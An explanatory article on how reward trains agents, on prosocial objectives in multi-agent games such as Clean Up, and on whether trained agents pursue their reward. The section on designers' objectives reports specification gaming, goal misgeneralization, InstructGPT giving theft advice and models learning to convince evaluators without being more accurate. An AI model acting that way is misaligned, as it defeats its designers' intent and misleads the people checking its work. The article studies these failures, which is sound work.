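# Designer-specified reward functions and the learned goals of trained agents

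## How reward trains an agent and how prosocial agents count it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by scoring what it does. The designers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to the program's actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to earn a higher total. Researchers have used these methods to train game-playing programs and robots, and developers also use them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training produces a neural network with certain habits, but researchers disagree about whether the network pursues the reward itself, the things that earned reward during training, or something else that happened to go along with them.

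The disagreement matters for some research on cooperation. A common way to get trained agents that share an environment to cooperate is to make each agent's objective depend partly on how the others are doing, usually measured by their rewards. Agents with such an objective are called prosocial, and the others are their co-players. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) describe a reward as an agent's private signal of how good an experience was. By that description, an agent that adds a co-player's reward to its own objective is looking after the co-player. The description is harder to defend if training has left the co-player pursuing something other than its reward.

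### From observation to return

In this field, an agent is whatever chooses the actions, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (in the games below, a small image of its surroundings), takes an action such as stepping left, and gets a reward, a single number. The action changes the environment, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action.

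Training aims at the total over time, which researchers call the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, writes the return from step t onward as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

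Many learners also have a critic, a second output that predicts how much return is still to come. The policy alone picks the actions, but training uses the critic's predictions to update it. The update makes an action more probable if it leads to more return than the critic predicted, and less probable if it leads to less.

In this scheme, reward is an input to the learning algorithm. Including it in the policy's observations as well is a separate design choice that some researchers make and others don't. The literature is a little inconsistent on this point. Murphy first describes a general agent that computes its own reward by comparing its state with an internal goal, then a few pages later adopts the standard formalism, in which the environment supplies the reward.

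A language model fits the same scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model's policy as the probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A separate reward model scores the response. This reward model is one kind of grader, the automated process that scores a language model's outputs. Murphy notes that an episode in the usual reasoning benchmarks is just one question and one answer.

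### Clean Up

When several agents share an environment, each has its own observations, policy and reward, and what is best for one may be bad for the group. A standard test case is the game Clean Up, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used with five players. An orchard and a body of water lie some distance apart on a grid. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the water and slows the regrowth of apples, until beyond a threshold none grow at all. Every episode starts with the waste just past that threshold, so no apples grow until someone leaves the orchard to clean the water, and cleaning earns no reward.

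*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the game in which an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each player sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. Players can also fire a beam at one another. Each shot reduces the shooter's reward by 1, and a hit reduces the target's reward by 50.

Hughes and colleagues call such a game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect. A cooperator must do better among cooperators than alone among defectors. Defecting must also beat cooperating for the individual when few others cooperate, when many do, or in both cases. Clean Up is too large a game to work out these payoffs by hand, so the researchers measured them. They forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest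 a small group reward so that they would clean. They then compared what a cleaner and a free-rider earned at each mix of the two, and found that Clean Up met all three conditions.

Agents that learn only from their own reward do badly in the game. McKee and colleagues trained four populations of 30 selfish agents each, drawing five players at a time. Early on, the agents lost heavily because they kept firing the beam. They learned to stop firing but never learned to keep the water clean. A group's combined return settled at about −10 on average, although a group that cleaned could have collected hundreds of apples.

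### Formulas for counting a co-player's reward

The simplest remedy is a weighted sum. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give agent i, whose partner is j, the objective

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

where R is reward. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 counts only its partner's. They studied the Stag Hunt, in which each of two players chooses between hunting and foraging. In their main experiment, hunting together pays each player 2 and foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, while hunting alone goes badly.

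Suppose a lone hunter loses 2. A selfish player then does better by hunting only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. With α = 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because the player gives half as much weight to its own loss from hunting alone and now gives some weight to its partner's loss from doing so. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in general, raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. They mostly kept α at or below 0.5, because an agent with α close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for both itself and the pair's total reward.

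In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. In each round, the game randomly set how much each kind of item was worth to each agent, between 0 and 10, and hid each agent's values from the other. An agent's own reward was the value to it of the items it ended up with. Prosocial agents were trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, so each one's training signal depended partly on values it could not observe while it played. Prosocial agents that could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols reached 99% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 75% for selfish agents with the same channel.

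In a game as long as Clean Up the reward at a single step is a poor guide to who is doing well, since the player eating an apple right now may have eaten none before. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a fading total for every player,

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

where λ is a second fading factor that the designers set. If γλ were 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago would still count for 0.35. Their agents can observe every player's total at each step.

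Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, expresses the balance between self and others as an angle. In the version of Mohamed and colleagues, the agent's own reward gains an extra term,

α(cos φ · xᵢ + sin φ · x̄)

where xᵢ is the agent's own fading total and x̄ the average of the others' totals. At φ = 0° the extra term leaves the others out, at 45° it weights both sides equally, and at 90° it contains only the others' earnings.

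McKee and colleagues gave the same name to something rather different. They take the angle θ whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and penalize the agent for missing a target angle:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ(target) − θ|

The target angle represents a ratio of rewards, so doubling everyone's reward doesn't change the angle, and a co-player can have too much as well as too little. In Clean Up, populations in which every agent had a target of 45°, meaning equal concern for itself and others, failed to get the water clean and earned almost nothing (a combined return of 1.1). Populations at 90° earned 564, and mixed populations averaging 75° earned 1,939. These figures have large spreads, though, and McKee and colleagues chose the weight w by testing values on 90° populations, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

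Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took over from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, penalizes differences:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α · (average of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)) − β · (average of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0))

Both averages run over the other players j. The first penalty applies when the agent is behind another player and the second when it is ahead, and Hughes and colleagues liken them to envy and guilt. In the long games they compare the fading totals instead of single rewards. The guilt term helped in Clean Up, where a free-rider in the orchard gets ahead of the cleaners and is penalized immediately, long before the apples run out. The envy term did little there but worked well in a second game, Harvest, where the danger is overpicking. Agents with the envy term punished those who took too much.

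The differences between these rules are visible in a simple example where an agent has a total of 4 and its only co-player eats one more apple. The inequity-aversion row uses α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values with which Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results.

| Rule | Co-player goes from 2 to 3 | Co-player goes from 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | objective rises by 0.5 | objective rises by 0.5 |
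| Social value orientation as a weighting, φ = 45°, α = 1 | objective rises by 0.71 | objective rises by 0.71 |
| Social value orientation as a target of 45° | miss shrinks from 18.4° to 8.1° | miss grows from 11.3° to 15.3° |
| Inequity aversion | objective rises by 0.05 | objective falls by 5 |

The label "prosocial" covers agents whose objective rises with every apple a co-player eats, and also agents whose objective drops sharply when a co-player who is already ahead eats another. Both kinds use the same input, the co-player's reward. The weighted sum uses that reward directly, social value orientation puts it into an average or a ratio, and inequity aversion uses the difference between it and the agent's own reward. Mohamed and colleagues note that each of their own three terms, which include social value orientation and inequity aversion, requires the other agents' rewards. In Clean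 Up, these rewards are 1 for eating an apple, −1 for firing a shot and −50 for being hit. The formulas do not include where the co-player is heading, what it keeps choosing when it has a choice, or how it would behave on a different map.

### What designers wish for, write down and get

Designers write the rule that assigns rewards, and that rule can differ both from what they wanted and from what the trained agent does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier work by Ortega and colleagues in distinguishing three objectives. The ideal objective is the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective is the one they use to build the system, which in reinforcement learning is the reward function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the trained system does.

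Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a robot that moves a mug to illustrate the difference between what designers want, what they specify, and what the robot does. The designers want the mug in a new place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. They write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and wrong placement. The robot's behavior may match neither the designers' goal nor the formula.

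Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). In one of their cases, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar experiment with language models, in which feedback on answers made the models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate.

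Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where a system in a new situation is still capable of doing what its designers intended, but its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent that merely gets stuck or acts aimlessly does not qualify. One of their agents, which earned points for apples and never for shields, went on collecting shields after the monsters that made shields useful had gone. The reward function was sound, but the agent had trained in short episodes with monsters almost always present, so a policy that always preferred shields and a policy that preferred them only in danger would both have scored well.

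The score is often a good way to tell the two failures apart. The circling boat collects plenty of reward, so the fault lies in what its designers chose to reward, whereas the shield collector gives up apples it could have had. This check only works if one knows what training rewarded, which can be hard to establish with language models. Shah and colleagues leave one such case open. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried the habit over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the fault would lie in what the developers rewarded.

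Their definition of a goal is deliberately minimal. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if an observer can view the system as doing that task well there. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Because the definition is relative to a setting, several goals can fit the same behaviour in training and can be told apart only in a new setting.

Suppose a co-player learned to play Clean Up on a map where the orchard was always to the east, with a reward of 1 for each apple. Going after apples and going east would have earned about the same reward, and training happened to produce a policy of going east. A prosocial agent with α = 0.5 now joins it on a new map where the orchard is to the west. The prosocial agent cleans the water, and apples grow. The co-player heads east, collects one stray apple because it happens to walk over it, and leaves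 the rest. The game records a reward of 1 for the co-player, and the prosocial agent's objective rises by 0.5. It is unclear whether the prosocial agent has done anything for its co-player or has only raised a number that the co-player's designers chose for training it.

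## The view that reward is the co-player's payoff

On the usual view in multi-agent research, raising a co-player's reward helps the co-player, because a player's reward is its payoff. Researchers rarely argue for this view. They build it into the Markov game, their standard formal model of agents that share an environment and each receive a reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) treats "reward" and game theory's "payoff" as synonyms. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) explains that the return a player can expect, given everyone's policies, takes the place of the payoff in a one-shot game. On this view, adding a co-player's return to one's own matches how psychologists and economists model an altruist, as someone who gives weight to another person's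 payoff.

Standard definitions of an agent support the view. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the agent's goal as making decisions that maximize its long-term reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines each player as trying to maximize its own discounted return. If these definitions are right, a player's return measures how well it is achieving its only goal.

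### When a reward can express a goal

The definition would be a poor one if many goals could not be expressed as a reward. In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it is true.

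They take a goal to be a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
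- Independence: mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility for every history, and one could already define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. But that reward might depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas reward functions in practice usually look only at the latest step. Researchers call a reward of this simpler kind Markov. The fifth condition makes it possible. If two histories both get the same extra step t at the front, the strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some reward function r satisfies

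u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h, where u is utility. This is the discounted return of the previous section in recursive form, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

Some goals fail the conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one example, an agent has two situations and two actions, and its behaviour is acceptable only if it acts differently in each situation. A reward for a single step can't depend on what the agent does in the other situation, and Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition. A goal with a hard limit, such as maximizing one total while keeping the expected value of another non-negative, can violate independence and continuity. Adding a record of earlier events to the situation fixes some of these cases. The goal of eating apples in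 Clean Up doesn't have these problems.

The theorem derives a reward from preferences, so it matters whose preferences they are. Bowling and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, the learning agent holds the preferences itself. In the second, which they note is often the case in practice, a designer holds them and sends the agent a learning signal that reflects them. Nearly every co-player in the experiments on prosocial agents falls under the second case. For such a co-player, the theorem shows that a reward can express what the designer wants from it. Training is supposed to make this the co-player's own goal, but that is a further step the theorem doesn't cover.

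Training supplies something close to it in simple cases. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the return that follows each action in each situation. In a small environment that doesn't change, it provably reaches an optimal policy for its reward, as long as it keeps trying every action in every situation and its updates shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantees are weaker with several learners. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if agents learn independently and settle on deterministic strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could get more reward by changing only its own strategy. The standard proofs don't guarantee that the agents will settle, because they assume an unchanging environment, and each learner's environment includes other learners that keep changing.

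The view is strongest for a co-player that has finished training at an equilibrium and stays in its training environment. Given how the others play, it could not get more reward, so describing it as a reward maximizer predicts its behaviour well. It may still not have reward as its goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal.

### The sum as a measure of the designers' success

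A more modest defence doesn't depend on what the co-player wants. Designers need some measure of whether a group of agents is doing its job, and the sum of rewards is an obvious one. Wei and colleagues describe a group's combined return as a clear indication of how well its members coordinate. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, go further and define prosocial behaviour as behaviour that increases the sum of everyone's rewards. Designers who want apples eaten in Clean Up have a reason to train on that sum, and for them the apple that the eastbound co-player picked up by accident counts as much as any other. They don't have to decide whether an apple is good for the agent that eats it, which is a question for theories of welfare.

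The objections to this defence are mostly practical. Wang and colleagues point out that someone must be able to rewrite the agents' objectives, which is unrealistic if the agents have different owners. They propose instead that selfish agents give one another some of their reward during training. Kong and colleagues object that an agent often cannot access its co-players' reward functions, and Mohamed and colleagues look for cooperation among agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

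### Results from counting rewards

The modest defence rests on usefulness, so it depends on results, and the early ones were encouraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what happens if a designer controls only one of the players. In their basic Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial, with α = 0.5, led pairs to hunt together almost as reliably as making both prosocial. They also placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star-shaped network, making just the central agent prosocial could make the whole group much more likely to end up hunting. When all five agents were neighbours, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, where the lowest effort by any of five players determined what all of them earned, the players coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

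Two of their larger games, both on a 5-by-5 grid, show that the benefit of making one agent prosocial depends on the game. In Harvest (not the game of that name described earlier), picking a young plant gives 1 point to the picker, and picking a mature one gives 2 points to both players. A single prosocial agent helped because once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. In the second game, a stag chases whichever agent is nearer. Catching it together earns each agent 5 points, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. Agents that are still exploring mostly meet the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it, and making one agent prosocial helped little.

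Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend prosociality partly on selfish grounds. In a Stag Hunt, both players agree on which outcome is best, so an agent that counts its partner's reward as well as its own can end up with more reward of its own. They warn that this benefit doesn't carry over to social dilemmas, where the partner may exploit the agent, and that counting rewards that the agent barely influences makes its training signal noisier.

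McKee and colleagues tested social dilemmas directly, with 12 uniform populations and 80 mixed ones in each of two games. The mixed populations did best in Clean Up but not in HarvestPatch, where apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies for good once players strip it bare. In HarvestPatch, populations in which every agent had a target of 90° earned a combined return of 1,553, compared with 588 for selfish populations and 1,168 for mixed populations averaging 75°. The 90° populations also shared their return very unequally, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.76 for the mixed populations and 0.90 for the selfish ones. Although every agent in them preferred that the others be rewarded, some still had to eat the apples, and a few came to specialize in doing so.

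McKee and colleagues concluded that a high combined return can hide severe inequality, and they switched to comparing median returns. Mixed populations had higher medians than uniform ones in both games, with 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Clean Up.

Later experiments have been harder on the plain sum. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean fail. When each agent's reward was the average of the two players' rewards, all ten runs ended the same way, with one agent cleaning and the other eating almost all the apples. Wei and colleagues compared this with the objective

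Uᵢ = (a·Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a)·Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is a player's return (for negative returns they use a variant) and a is the weight an agent gives its own. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour equal returns. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and together they earned 0.31 per step, against 0.18 for the agents that averaged. Wei and colleagues did search for good values of a and ρ, an advantage the averaging agents did not have.

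In 2026, Xu and colleagues found a larger gap with seven agents playing 100-step episodes of Clean Up. Agents that maximized the plain sum of returns levelled off at about 40 apples per episode for the whole group. Only two of the seven learned to harvest, and inequality was close to 0.8 on the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares. Agents that maximized the sum of the logarithms of everyone's returns reached about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly. A logarithm rises most steeply near zero, so this objective gives the most weight to the agent with the lowest return.

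In both experiments, agents trained on the plain sum finished with a smaller sum than agents trained on something else, so the problem was in the learning. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent whose reward includes six other players' rewards gets credit for many things its own action did not cause, and may settle into a poor role. The logarithm reduces this problem by dividing each player's contribution to the training updates by that player's expected return. This is evidence against training on the plain sum in a game like Clean Up, but not against using the sum to measure success, since Xu and colleagues judged efficiency by the total number of apples.

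### Multiplying a co-player's reward by 10

In Clean Up every player has the same reward function, so a reward of 1 means one apple no matter who eats it. The sum of the players' rewards is harder to interpret if different designers chose the reward values for different players.

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 10 multiplies the return of each of its policies by 10, so the optimal policies stay the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds for any positive factor and in any environment modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov game with a single player. Training may still go differently, because bigger rewards can produce bigger updates.

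Now suppose a prosocial agent A gives equal weight to its own return and that of its co-player B, and has two options.

| Option | A's return | B's return | Sum | Sum after multiplying B's rewards by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

A chooses X before the change and Y after it, although B's optimal policies are the same in both cases. Any factor above 1.5 reverses the choice. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, multiplying B's rewards by 10 has the same effect on A's choices as raising α from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91. Their usual limit of 0.5 on α ensures that an agent gives up its own reward only when the pair's total rises. But rescaling B's rewards changes that total, and therefore which sacrifices the limit permits.

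The other rules are also sensitive to the scale of the co-player's reward. Suppose an agent has a total of 4 and its co-player has 2. Under McKee and colleagues' rule with a target of 45°, the agent is 18° short of its target, and a gain for the co-player would bring it closer. Multiplying the co-player's total by 10 puts the agent 34° past the target, so a loss for the co-player would now bring it closer. With the inequity-aversion weights that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the same change takes the agent from 2 ahead, which lowers its reward by 0.1, to 16 behind, which lowers it by 80.

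### Reward shaping

Scale is not the only thing designers can change without affecting which policy is best. They often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for instance for getting closer to a target, and a careless bonus can lead to specification gaming. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

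γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an episode of T steps, if G is the ordinary return, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

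The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, which the agent doesn't control. The term Φ(s_T) depends on where it ends, and could reward the agent for finishing in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state, as does Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. (If the episode never ends, discounting makes the last term vanish as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.) With a terminal potential of zero, the returns of all policies from a given start state shift by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus that depends on the states and action but lacks this form will change the best policy in some environments.

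This kind of change does not affect the choices of a prosocial agent that adds its co-player's return to its own. If B's designers shape B's reward, the sum shifts by the same constant as B's return, so A ranks its options as before. Shaping can alter A's choices if A's rule compares the two returns. Suppose A minimizes the gap between them and must choose between P, where A gets 4 and B gets 6, and Q, where each gets 3. A chooses Q. If B's designers then add a potential with Φ(s₀) = 3 and zero at the end, B's return falls to 3 under P and to 0 under Q, so A chooses P.

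| Rule | Before shaping | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | P 5, Q 3: P is better | P 3.5, Q 1.5: P is better |
| Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.05 | P −6, Q 3: Q is better | P 3.95, Q 2.85: P is better |
| Distance from a target of 45° | P 11.3°, Q 0°: Q is closer | P 8.1°, Q 45°: P is closer |

Before the change, an inequity-averse A avoids P because B would end up ahead. After the change, B is behind under both options, so A takes P. The table uses whole-episode returns for simplicity. Hughes and colleagues' agents instead compare running totals at every step. Shaping can interfere with this comparison in more ways, because it also changes when the reward arrives.

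A co-player with a shaped reward need not learn differently from one without it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that has the potential added to its initial Q-values. For a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour at any point in training. An inequity-averse agent could still treat them quite differently, because their rewards differ.

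### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

Defenders of counting rewards can reply that economists face the same problem. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person's utilities are fixed only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so adding up different people's utilities is just as arbitrary. Rewards are slightly less arbitrary in one respect, since Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward that expresses a goal in their sense is unique up to a positive factor. This leaves no room for shaping, because their preferences cover every possible history, including ones that break off early, whereas shaping only has to preserve the ranking of policies. But the positive factor is still arbitrary, and it is what reversed the choice between X and Y.

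The reply shows that other respected concepts share reward's problem, but the sum is still arbitrary. A's preferences and B's preferences don't determine whether B's gain is bigger than A's loss, so adding them up requires a further premise. The economic model behind inequity aversion avoids the difficulty because it compares amounts of money, which everyone counts in the same unit. Wang and colleagues let agents give reward away, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty. A gift of 1 unit from A arrives as 1 unit for B, and if B's designers had multiplied B's other rewards by 10, the same gift would matter a tenth as much in B's training.

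One could try to remove the arbitrariness by normalizing. Kong and colleagues do this within a single agent, which judges how friendly a co-player's action was by dividing the action's effect on its own predicted return by the gap between the best and the worst the co-player could have done. Applied across agents, the same idea would set each agent's worst available return to 0 and its best to 1. Multiplying B's rewards by 10 or adding a constant to B's return would then have no effect. This assumes that going from worst to best matters equally for every agent. In the example, X and Y would tie, since each gives one agent its best outcome and the other its worst. Adding a third option, Z, in which A gets 0 and B gets −2, would break the tie even though nobody would choose Z. It lowers the bottom of B's range, so B's 0 under X would count as 0.5, and X would score 1.5 to Y's 1. In Clean Up,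 where a player loses 50 reward when hit, the bottom of the player's range would depend mostly on how often the others could shoot it.

Xu and colleagues remove the scale in another way, by summing logarithms. Multiplying B's return by 10 adds log 10 to the score of every option, so the ranking doesn't change. But a logarithm needs a positive number, so someone has to choose where zero is. Xu and colleagues assume that all rewards are positive in their Markov games, and in one-shot games they first subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get. The choice of zero can change which option ranks higher. If A gets 4 and B gets 1 under one option, and A gets 1 and B gets 3 under another, the sum of logarithms is higher for the first, because 4 × 1 is more than 1 × 3. If shaping lowers B's return by 0.5 in both cases, the sum is higher for the second, because 4 × 0.5 is less than 1 × 2.5.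 The plain sum of returns is higher for the first option both times.

Designers can also stipulate how agents' rewards compare by giving every agent the same reward function, as in Clean Up, or by drawing every agent's values from the same range, as in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game. That seems reasonable for copies of one agent trained by one team. But if two teams trained their agents separately, and one used 10 for a success where the other used 1, somebody has to choose how to convert one scale to the other, because the conversion can't be inferred from the agents' behavior.

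## The view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the usual view mistakes a training signal for a goal. Reward strengthens some of an agent's habits and weakens others, and what the agent ends up pursuing depends on which habits it strengthened. If Turner is right, a co-player's reward is better evidence of what its designers trained it on than of what it now pursues.

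### Turner's three claims

Turner denies that reward is an agent's goal by definition. The papers he quotes describe an agent's job as maximizing long-run reward, much like the definitions in the previous section, and he objects that they offer little or no evidence that trained agents do this. Whether a network pursues reward depends on what training does to the network, not on a definition. In a review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed with this much but thought that various forms of reward-seeking were still very likely.

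Turner also claims that a reward function does not express how good outcomes are. He thinks most practitioners see a reward for putting trash in a bin as a measure of how good it is to have the trash there, whereas he sees it as part of a schedule that reinforces habits of recognizing and carrying trash. Shaping bonuses fit his view well, since designers who reward a robot for approaching a target don't usually think that being near the target is valuable. The claim is too strong if it means that a reward function can never express a preference, because Bowling and colleagues proved that it can under their conditions. It is easier to defend as a claim about training, since the learning algorithm only uses the rewards to change the network, whatever the designers meant by them.

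The remaining claim is a prediction that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value their reward signal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person with that preference might choose to get the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over eating pizza without the reward. Most agents never face such a choice in training, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent is a reward optimizer.

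### The policy-gradient formula

Turner's argument rests on how a common family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, uses reward. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network and J(θ) for the return that the policy can expect. Then

J(θ) = Σ π(τ) · G(τ)

where the sum runs over every possible episode τ, π(τ) is the probability of that episode under the policy, and G(τ) is its return. Training moves θ in the direction in which J rises fastest, the gradient ∇J. Changing the weights changes how likely each episode is but not the return that a given episode earns, so only π needs differentiating:

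∇J(θ) = Σ G(τ) · ∇π(τ)

Nobody can add up every possible episode. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over episodes that the policy actually produces. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what followed. The environment's part doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out, leaving

∇J(θ) = average of [ G(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

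where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ the situation in which the agent took it. Each ∇log π term is a direction in which to change the weights so that this action becomes more likely in this situation. The return multiplies that direction. It sets how far the weights move, and a negative return reverses the movement. Reward does not enter the formula in any other way.

In practice, researchers subtract a baseline b, such as the average return, from G. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this makes the estimated gradient less noisy without biasing it. The action probabilities must add up to 1, so the directions average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant such as b doesn't change that.

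Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early method of this kind, called REINFORCE. After a single action and a reward r, it changes each weight w by

Δw = α · (r − b) · ∂log π(a)/∂w

where α is the learning rate. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh apply the same idea to a very small policy that has just one adjustable number, called a preference, for each action. A function called softmax turns preferences into probabilities, so that equal preferences give equal probabilities. The update raises the preference of the chosen action by α(r − b)(1 − π) and lowers that of every other action by α(r − b)π, where π is that action's own probability.

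Suppose there are two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the agent picks the first and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, the first preference rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the second falls by the same amount. The gap between them is now 0.05, so the first action has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)), or about 0.5125. Other numbers give different results:

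| Reward | Baseline | Learning rate | New probability of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 100.5 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.6225 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6225 |

A reward of 101 has the same effect as a reward of 1 if the baseline is also 100 higher. Multiplying the reward and baseline by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. This fits Turner's description of reward as a tool for adjusting a network, but it doesn't rule out that reward is a utility, since utilities also have an arbitrary scale and zero.

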